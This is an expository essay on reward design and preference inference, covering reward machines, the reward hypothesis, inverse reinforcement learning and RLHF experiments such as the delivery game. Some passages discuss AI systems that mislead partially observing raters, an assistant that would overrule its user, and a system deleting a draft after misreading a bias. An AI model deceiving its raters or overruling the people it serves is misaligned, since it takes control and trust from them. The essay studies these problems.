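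Even tallies grow if the process never ends. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove that the range a system must track for each person grows in proportion to time, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. Their solution is to let the past fade. If $u_t$ is what someone receives at time $t$, the memory is

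$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

which never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most anyone can receive at once. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the limit is ten times that amount, however long the process runs.

Fading memory also changes what counts as fair. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten rounds, and then Bob joins. A system with perfect memory might give Bob almost everything until he caught up, which could be unfair to Alice, since she had nobody to share with in those ten rounds. A system with fading memory would stop compensating him sooner. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. But someone who has waited years for her turn might object if the system stopped counting her wait in order to save memory.

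Someone also has to decide which past events a reward machine should track. A program can try to learn the machine from data, but *FORM* (2025) reports that this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states and observable events grows. Learned reward models that take in whole histories don't need a reward machine, but they do need data to learn which parts of a history matter.

### When is a Markov reward enough?

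The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They begin with preferences over histories and over lotteries between histories, so these preferences can depend on how an outcome came about.

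Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Two are transitivity, which Maurice's circle seemed to break, and the independence axiom. The third, completeness, requires that a person can compare any two lotteries. The fourth, continuity, requires that if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

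Together, the four axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. A system could turn this utility into rewards by rewarding each step by the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. But in general, it would have to remember the whole history to calculate that amount.

For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy an axiom that the paper calls temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot h$ for the history $h$ with one more step, $t$, placed in front of it. With this axiom added, there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

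$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

An earlier step can add a fixed amount of reward and make what follows matter less, but it can't reverse the ranking of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward of this kind exactly when they satisfy all five axioms, and have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Ana's letters show what the extra axiom excludes. Let $A$ be "the assistant does Thursday's letter" and $B$ "Ana does Thursday's letter". Whatever happened on Monday,

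$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, what happened on Monday can't reverse the sign of this difference. But Ana prefers $A$ if she did Monday's letter and $B$ if the assistant did, so the sign has to reverse.

It would be odd to call her irrational for that. Her preference becomes representable once the description of Thursday includes who did Monday's letter, even though Ana herself hasn't changed. The extra axiom is better understood as a test of whether each step is described in enough detail to capture the preference. The other axioms are more plausible as rules for rational preference, though the example of the mother with the coin is a reason to doubt independence, and some process preferences are a reason to doubt continuity.

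Ana might refuse to let the assistant sign a translation in her name, however much time it saved. Continuity requires her to accept some small enough risk of a false signature in exchange for a time saving she wants. If she rejects every such trade, no single number can represent her preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes when such preferences need two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

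In a related result, Skalse and Abate consider a designer who has several rewards and a rule for combining them into a ranking of policies. They show that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic priority, where a less important reward only breaks ties, and it excludes judging a policy by its worst score. Judging by the worst score is a natural rule for fairness because it favours whoever is doing worst, but following it may require knowing how much each person has already had.

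*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists eleven ways of writing down goals and classes eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 methods in pairs and concluded that none can express nearly everything and also be easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines can express some tasks that temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually" and "always", cannot, and vice versa.

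### Facts that nobody recorded

The state did not include who did Monday's letter, but the name could be found in the office log. Sometimes no such record exists. If a system stores only the words of a friend's letter, its entries for a handwritten original and a program's imitation are identical. Neither more memory nor a more expressive kind of reward would separate them. The designer has to start recording something new, such as where the letter came from, and that will not help with letters already on file.

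The system may also have information that its human judges lack. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what happened. Even if the system knows exactly how their view is limited and how they choose, their feedback determines the scores of trajectories only up to a constant and what the paper calls the *ambiguity*, a set of changes to the scores that would leave all the feedback the same. The ambiguity disappears in some cases, but in others, scores that fit all the feedback lead to behaviour that is very bad by those people's real standards.

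Suppose the assistant pesters Ana's colleague for help with the idioms, and Ana sees only the finished translation. She gives it the same rating whether or not she would mind the pestering. So even if the system knows about the pestering, it can't learn from her ratings what she would think of it. The direct remedy is to show her more of what happened, or to ask her.

### What would have happened

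Reward functions would be unable to express some preferences even if the system kept a complete record of what happened. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the chosen action in the starting state never leads to the other state. The designer accepts only the policy that would take a particular action in that other state. A policy that differs only in that action produces the same trajectory, so it gets the same score whatever the rewards are.

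Suppose Ana works with an assistant for a year and never objects to anything it does. One version of the assistant would have stopped if she had objected. Another would have overruled her. The two versions leave identical logs. Let $G(h)$ be any score for a complete history, however much of the past it takes into account. A policy's expected score is

$$\sum_h P(h)\,G(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that the policy produces history $h$. Both versions produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so no choice of $G$ can separate them. Yet Ana could reasonably care a great deal which one she had. With one of them she was in charge all year, and with the other she was lucky that they never disagreed.

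Work on the reward hypothesis tends to rule out preferences that depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same distribution over histories, and Miura calls sets of policies that violate this assumption inconsistent. The assumption is harmless for a task like balancing a pole, but much less so for preferences about consent and control, because whether a person really made a decision depends partly on what would have happened if they had decided differently.

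Fairness can raise the same difficulty. If the mother flips a coin in view of her children, the history includes the flip and a reward can depend on it. But the history does not show whether she would have given the treat to Benjamin if the coin had landed the other way.

Subramani and colleagues show that scoring policies directly, instead of the histories they produce, can distinguish two policies that differ only in states neither ever visits. But they suspect that methods this general are too hard to optimise. Scoring policies directly would also require knowing what the assistant would do in situations that have not come up.

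Skalse and Abate propose a more limited extension, *modal* rewards, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, an ordinary reward can produce the same ranking of policies, because a designer can list the states from which return is possible. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference. A designer who wanted Ana always to be able to take a job back from the assistant would need a new list, for every office, of the states in which she can.

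Modal rewards depend on the state, the action and how the environment responds to actions, but not on what the assistant itself would have done in another state. So they would not distinguish the obedient assistant from the one that would have overruled Ana. They could protect her ability to undo a translation if that ability depends on the software and not on the assistant's cooperation.

A simpler approach is to make the untested situation happen. If Ana objects to one job in a hundred, the two assistants produce different histories. A penalty of 100 points for overruling her then lowers the disobedient assistant's reward by an average of one point per job, so an ordinary reward function is enough to distinguish them. Occasional practice objections would also work, provided the assistant could not tell them from real ones.

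## Inferring process preferences from behaviour

Suppose Ana's office keeps a record of who translates each text and how long it takes. A reward function can then express a wish to do the work herself, but a system still has to infer from her choices whether she has that wish. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer this and estimate how strong the wish is, but only under assumptions that her behaviour alone cannot confirm.

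### From choices to rewards

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Many different reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

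Real people do not always behave optimally, so later methods mostly assume noisy-rational choice. A typical one works like this:

1. A designer lists the features that might matter, such as the hours spent and who did the translation. The reward is a weighted sum of these features.
2. The program guesses the weights.
3. It calculates how a noisy-rational person with those weights would behave.
4. It raises the weight of any feature that turns up more often in the person's real behaviour than in the prediction, lowers the others, and repeats until the two match.

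In Ana's case, let $d$ be how much better it is for her to translate a text than to delegate it. The Bradley–Terry formula, with a number $b$ added for how reliably she chooses the better option, gives the probability that she translates it herself:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b d}}.$$

If $b$ is zero she chooses at random, and as $b$ grows she makes fewer mistakes.

Ana translates 80% of her texts herself. Each one takes her two extra hours, and an hour is worth 1 unit to her. The program starts with $b = 1$ and gives no weight to who translates, so $d = -2$ and it predicts that she will translate only 12% herself. Since she does far more, it raises the weight on "Ana translated it" to 3.39, which makes $d = 1.39$ and the prediction 80%.

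According to this result, an assistant that did all her translations would save her 2 units of time per text but take away something worth 3.39.

### Four readings of the same choices

The figure of 3.39 depends on assumptions about what Ana might care about, how she chooses and what she believes. Changing any one of them gives another explanation that fits just as well, because her choices tell us only that

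$$b d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

The program can weigh only the features on its list. If the list includes hours but not who did the translation, the program raises the value of an hour instead. It stops when each extra hour is worth +0.69, since two extra hours again make $d = 1.39$. These values would imply that Ana likes spending time on texts, and a system acting on them might slow down her dictionary software so that each text takes her longer.

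The method can learn process preferences on a large scale when it includes the right features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Someone who chooses the prettier of two equally fast routes to the same address has a process-dependent preference, and the project could learn it because the data distinguished the routes.

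Noisy-rational choice also requires $b$ to be positive. If $b$ could be negative, Ana's choices wouldn't have to mean that something makes up for her lost hours. With $d = -2$ and $b = -0.69$, for example, she knows that delegating is better and tends to choose the worse option on purpose. Her 80% record is consistent with this explanation, though hardly anyone would believe it.

Finally, most methods assume that people's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust call this a "strong identifying assumption" and point out that even methods that never model beliefs rely on it. Suppose Ana has no wish to translate, but thinks there is a 34% chance that the assistant will make a mistake that loses her 10 units. The real chance is close to zero. Doing the work herself then seems to save her 3.39 units on average, which is worth two hours.

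These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. The table gives the share of texts that Ana would translate herself. The longer text would take her four extra hours, the bonus pays her 1 unit for each text she delegates, and the guarantee covers any loss the assistant causes.

| Explanation | Usual text | Text twice as long | Bonus for delegating | Guarantee against loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
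| She chooses badly on purpose | 80% | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| She likes each hour of work | 80% | 94% | 60% | 80% |
| She values doing it herself | 80% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| She fears a costly mistake | 80% | 35% | 60% | 12% |

Longer texts test whether Ana's reason for translating gets stronger as the work takes more hours. The bonus tests whether she is choosing badly on purpose, because someone doing that would delegate even less once delegating paid more. The guarantee separates fear of mistakes from a wish to do the work herself. However, if Ana expects mistakes in longer texts to be more serious, fear of mistakes would predict a figure above 35%. The guarantee also works only if she believes in it.

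Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind for noisy-rational behaviour. If a person has the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, her behaviour in both determines that function up to a constant. A single environment is not enough because, as Rawat and Rust note, one can always take the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. For Ana, this gives −0.22 for translating and −1.61 for delegating. These rewards fit her record perfectly but don't predict what she would do with a longer text.

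The estimate also depends on the assumed noise level. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong guess about someone's randomness "simply amounts to a rescaled reward". Rescaling is harmless if every value changes together, since a value of 3.39 with hours worth 1 describes the same trade-off as 1.69 with hours worth 0.5. But if a designer has fixed the value of an hour at 1, perhaps from Ana's fees, the estimated value of doing it herself is 2.69 when $b = 2$ and 4.77 when $b = 0.5$.

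It is also unclear what the noise represents. Economists who use the same formula usually assume that people always choose the option they prefer, for reasons the observer can't always see. On that view, the 20% of texts that Ana delegates are not mistakes. Perhaps she delegates when she has a headache, and a system that left those texts to her would go against her preferences.

### More data may not help

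The bonus test worked because we assumed that Ana wants the bonus. Suppose instead that all her preferences are reversed, so she dislikes translating by 3.39 units, likes losing time and dislikes bonuses. Suppose also that $b = -1$, so she tends to choose whatever she likes less. This Ana behaves exactly like the Ana who values doing the translation herself, in every column of the table and in any other test.

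Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which contains all her biases and turns $R into her behaviour, $p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

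The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Letting the reward depend on history doesn't help either, because the result still holds when each state contains the whole past.

Two other explanations of Ana's choices are much more plausible than the one in which she is perverse. In the first, she values doing the work herself at 3.39 units. In the second, she gets nothing from doing it herself but overestimates its value by 3.39 units whenever she compares her options. She would make the same choices in every situation under both explanations, but if the assistant takes over, she loses 1.39 units per text under the first and gains 2 under the second.

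One might hope to choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument that this fails goes roughly as follows:

1. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
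2. Given the behaviour, a few extra lines of code define the kind of reward behind the emptiness objection, 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A planner that simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the behaviour.
3. This explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. The same goes for a reward of zero combined with a planner that ignores it.

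These two explanations are opposite extremes. Either Ana wants to do things exactly as she does them, so none of her habits can be a mistake, or she wants nothing and just follows a routine, so an assistant has no preferences to respect.

The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than either, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of the argument also requires a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give the correct explanation a one-character name. But even without the conjecture, simplicity can't single out the right explanation, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse Ana is about as simple as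 the ordinary one.

### Something has to count as an error

People nevertheless often judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts about what is never establish what ought to be without some further premise.

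Sometimes the assumption is easy to accept. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis in which economists worked out what servers believe about their chances with different serves, and argued that some of those beliefs are distorted. They could do this because they assumed that a server wants to win the game. Ana's goal, however, is in dispute. The 3.39 has to be an error if we assume that she wants only the text and her time, but it has to reflect something she values if we assume that she makes no systematic errors.

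Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. If the player were a program, one could read its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour.

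But even this requires knowing what the parts of the code mean, which is much harder to establish for a brain. Ana can at least give her reasons, but a system that uses them has to assume that she knows why she translates and isn't just rationalising a habit.

### Preferences that fit the split badly

Armstrong has since listed preferences that do not divide neatly into a reward and a planner. The theorem guarantees that some planner and reward will always reproduce the behaviour, so the difficulty is deciding which parts of a person are values and which are errors.

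One of his examples is a religious believer who wants to go on believing. She avoids sceptical arguments, though she is sure that her god would protect her from doubt if she looked into them. She says no when asked whether she wants to doubt her god, but yes when asked whether she wants to learn the truth. Her avoidance could be a bias that keeps her from the truth, or it could express a preference about what she will believe in future.

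Another example is someone who enjoys roller-coasters because they feel dangerous, while knowing that they are safe. A system that corrected this false feeling of danger would spoil the ride.

Armstrong also includes wishes about personal identity, such as wanting good experiences to happen to *me* and not just to someone. Ana's wish to be the translator is similar, because she wouldn't be satisfied if an equally enthusiastic colleague did the work. The list also includes resentment of manipulation, and people's tendency to react more to things getting better or worse than to how good things are. Finally, it includes values that make sense only in a particular context, such as loyalty to one's group, which Armstrong thinks has already lost some of its point now that people gain so much from dealing with outsiders.

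Some of these cases are harder than others. A reward function can handle a concern with improvement if the state records how things were yesterday. By Armstrong's own account, conformity to a group mostly fits the split, because once a system knows that someone wants to belong, it can treat much of what she does for the group as a means to that end. The believer's case is harder because recording more about her past would not show whether her avoidance is an error.

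The formalism handles resentment of control poorly. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her own behaviour serves it badly. By this definition, a system that leaves an irrational person alone is also overriding her, since it could have made her more rational. A system that best served her preferences would therefore take control away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that the formalism does not yet capture "self-determination", which is one of the process preferences that matter most when a machine decides whether to step in.

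### Writing specific errors into the model

Researchers can still make progress by assuming that people make particular kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that allows for false beliefs, random noise and a form of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by $1 + kt$, where $t$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience.

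With $k = 1$ per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the $100 comes due, she changes her mind and takes it. A "naive" discounter doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and arranges to avoid the temptation.

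The program infers a person's preferences from her path around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. In one test, she ends up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because on the second trip she takes a long way round that avoids passing a doughnut shop. Counting her choices alone would suggest that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed that she prefers the café.

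That is weak support. The survey's margin of error is seven points, so respondents may have been evenly split. Their judgement was also the only standard of success, because there was no real walker whose preferences anyone could check. But the experiment does show that a plausible model of error can reverse the conclusion that people want whatever they choose most often.

The program's hypotheses did not include process preferences. Its formula would have allowed them, since utility may depend on the action as well as the state, but in these examples Evans and colleagues attached utilities to the restaurants, so the program could not infer that the walker enjoyed walking. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations that had come up often in a pilot study, including that the walker took the detour because she wanted a long walk. They gave higher ratings to the explanation that she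 was avoiding temptation, which was sensible because they had already seen her take efficient routes to the café. The program's inference about the detour was similar, but its hypotheses did not include a desire for a long walk.

### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a system might try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) opens with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but a system that looked for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

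Here the wrong theory of error leads the system to infer a process preference that the student doesn't have. So adding process preferences to a system's hypotheses also carries a risk, because the system can mistake errors it can't otherwise explain for process preferences.

Shah and colleagues used simulated people to test a method of learning biases. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds, some chose optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were too confident or too cautious, with and without random noise. A neural network learned how each kind planned, and the program then used it to infer the rewards. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner could collect by following the inferred rewards.

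Averaged over all twelve kinds, the method that assumed optimal behaviour scored 67% and the one that assumed noisy-rational behaviour scored 80%. A network first trained on people with known rewards scored about 90%. A version without known rewards, which started from a simulated optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the data, scored about 85%.

When the researchers left out that optimal starting point, the score fell to around zero. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and assuming that people are nearly rational solved it. The version with known rewards relied on a different assumption and on 7,000 examples in which the researchers already knew what the person wanted, and nobody has such examples for Ana.

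The network also planned imprecisely. For a simulated person who planned optimally, an exact planner scored 98% and the two learned planners scored 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The averages look closer, since learning biases gained roughly 10 points over the noisy-rational assumption and imprecise planning lost roughly 11, but the loss was measured only for the optimal person.

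The hypotheses here also left out preferences about who acts. The reward could depend on the square but not on the action, so a simulated person could like being in a place but could not like doing something herself. If such a system were given Ana's choices, it would have to model her wish to translate as a bias, or distort the value of something else to account for it.

### When the model of the person is wrong

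Any formula that links preferences to behaviour will be wrong in some cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this difficulty from the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour. How much harm a wrong formula does depends on the kind of mistake.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that one can construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Ana's formula illustrates how this can happen. If she translates 99% of her texts herself, the inferred value of doing so is 6.6, but at 99.9% it is 8.9, so a change of less than one percentage point in her behaviour adds more than two hours' worth of value. Hong and Bhatia also found reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most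 in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

Irrational behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from her move which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist can infer her preference. The paper found that wrongly assuming noisy-rational choice harms inference far more than the irrationality itself does.

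*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, though it addresses errors rather than process preferences. It allows for people who act on a reward slightly different from their true one, and shows that what the system learns is then about as good as the person's own behaviour. That is reassuring if Ana is nearly right about what she wants, but if she wastes two hours on each text out of habit, a system that does as well as she does will keep wasting them.

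*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way throughout. It gives guarantees for some models of how people learn and proves that inference is impossible for others. Suppose Ana translated 90% of her texts herself in spring and 70% in autumn. Her average is still 80%, but she may be finding out that the assistant is better than she thought. In that case, the 3.39 would describe a passing stage in her learning.

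*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits a separate reliability value for each feature instead of one noise level for everything, because people who demonstrate a task to a robot may attend closely to some features and neglect others. The method also collects extra demonstrations aimed at the neglected features. Because it scores whole trajectories, a designer could include who did the work as a feature.

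This could change what an assistant should do for Ana. If she ignores the hours when choosing, doing the work herself needs to be worth only 1.39 to her to explain the 80%. That is less than the two hours it takes, so she would be better off delegating. Showing her a timesheet before each choice would help test whether she ignores the hours. She should then do the work herself only about 35% of the time if she had been ignoring them, and still 80% of the time if she had been counting them.

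## Experiments on learning rewards from people's judgements

A developer can show people two stretches of behaviour and ask which they prefer, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, instead of inferring what someone like Ana wants from her own behaviour. Working out a reward function from the answers requires an assumption about what people attend to when they compare two stretches.

### Judging by results or by decisions

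Most researchers assume that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a stretch is the sum of the rewards collected during it. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the partial returns of stretches $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2)}}.$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this formula ignores luck and the situation in which a stretch ends. Their example of luck is a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, so that buying one loses $1 on average. In one clip, a man buys a ticket and wins. In the other, he walks past without buying one. If each dollar counts as one unit of reward, the formula predicts that almost everyone will prefer the first clip, although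 buying the ticket was a bad decision.

Their other example is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts out safe but heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward in either clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspected that most readers would prefer the second.

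They proposed that people compare regret instead. Let $V(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ the most that anyone could expect after first taking action $a$. The regret of a stretch adds up what each decision gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Lower regret is better, so the prediction becomes

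$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, and walking past has a regret of 0. The formula therefore predicts that 73% of people will prefer the clip in which the man walks past, even if the other clip shows him winning.

When luck plays no part, regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(\text{start}) - \big[\Sigma + V(\text{end})\big].$$

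Suppose the scrape gives a reward of −5 and the crash a reward of −100. The car that heads for the wall starts with a value of 0 and ends with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The car that escapes starts with a value of −5, because its best possible outcome is a scrape. It then receives the −5 and ends safe with a value of 0, so its regret is 0.

Regret can distinguish some ways of reaching the same result. Two people may both end the day $50 richer, one through sensible work and the other by winning a bet at terrible odds. But regret only measures how good decisions are relative to a given reward, and people care about other things in a process too. Whether it matters who translates, for example, depends on the reward function. If the reward counts only texts and hours, Ana's translating has a regret of 2 per text. If it also gives her 3.39 for doing the work herself, delegating has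 a regret of 1.39.

Knox and colleagues also point out that the two formulas agree when both stretches start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no luck. Ana's two ways of getting her text translated meet these conditions, so a system would learn the same thing from her comparison whether it used partial return or regret.

### The delivery game

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, coins add $1, and roadblocks cost $1. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had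 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

Because the researchers had taught the subjects the payoffs, they could calculate what each formula predicted. They measured fit with a loss, which is lower when a formula gives more probability to the subjects' actual answers. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, so they gave the actual answers average probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but both formulas leave most of the variation unexplained, partly because subjects could answer that two drives were equally good.

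The researchers then used each formula to learn a reward function from the comparisons, and tested how well a van would drive if it followed that function. With about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always produced nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret formula did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the partial return formula. Without those data, partial return produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

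Partial return needed help because adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions about drives of equal length, but can reverse the task. A van that loses $1 per step should hurry to its destination, but if $2 is added to the reward for each step, the van gains $1 per step and should never arrive. A learner that uses partial return can't determine from comparisons between drives of equal length which of these tasks the subjects had in mind.

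The delivery game involves no luck, so a drive's regret is the amount by which it lowers the highest total profit the van can still reach. Someone who cared only about how much profit each drive cost would therefore give the same answers as someone who valued good decisions for their own sake. The better fit of regret is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it doesn't show whether they care how the van gets there.

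Methods that assume people judge by partial return have worked well, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how they could do so even if the assumption is false. When people judge by regret and a program assumes partial return, the program learns the *advantage* of each action, which is how it compares with the best action available. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less. If the program learns these numbers exactly, an agent that treats them as rewards still behaves optimally, though errors in them can make it choose worse actions.

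But advantages are a poor record of what a person values, because they also depend on the person's options. In the earlier example, Ana's advantage is 0 for translating and −1.39 for delegating. If a text takes twice as long, delegating it becomes the better choice for her by 0.61 units. A system that had stored the old advantages as her rewards would still leave the text for her to translate.

### Changing the question changes the answer

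Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either by results or by decisions, and that training or screen design could influence which they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three randomised studies with the delivery game. RLHF means reinforcement learning from human feedback. All participants learned the same payoffs, so differences between the groups should mostly reflect how people turned those payoffs into judgements.

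The first study showed one group the partial return of each drive and another group its regret, but didn't tell anyone to use these figures. A control group saw only the drives. In the second study, the researchers taught one group to judge by the score so far and another by the highest final score still possible. The second rule amounts to judging by regret, because both drives in a pair started in the same place and nothing was random. The third study changed only the question. It asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and the others either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

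An expanded version of the paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in 2026 gives the share of answers that matched each rule. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for the control group, and the second is for the group the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

| Study | People steered to partial return / steered to regret / control | Answers matching partial return | Answers matching regret |
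|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 64 / 65 / 50 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 / 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Wording of the question | 9 / 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the last. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference, perhaps because people already agreed with regret much more often than with partial return. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by ten percentage points.

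The training results are less surprising than they look, because the questions people answered after training had correct answers. The researchers asked one group which path had the highest score so far and the other which had the highest possible final score, so the study partly tested whether people could do the sums. When the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, the partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. The partial-return group had followed its rule about three-quarters of the time without being very convinced by it.

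The training and wording studies were also small. Their significance tests counted answers rather than people, and each person gave about 50 answers, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training study and 33 of 60 from the wording study, mostly for failing to understand the game. In the training study, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The study with figures on the screen had larger groups and provides the best evidence that people's judgements can shift.

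The 2026 version adds two experiments, each with ten people per group. In one, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged journeys in a space game with different payoffs. Training in partial return raised agreement with partial return in the space game from 60% to 86%, while agreement with regret stayed at 73% after training in regret.

The other experiment added luck to the delivery game. Some squares held tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere, so a good decision could turn out badly. This helps distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge how well things turned out, including the van's prospects at the end. Neither wording significantly moved people towards its intended rule. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to how things turned out, but it brought answers closer to the regret formula. In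 the control group, 66% of answers matched the rule about decisions and 68% matched the rule about how things turned out, so these ten people gave no clear sign of caring about decisions apart from their results.

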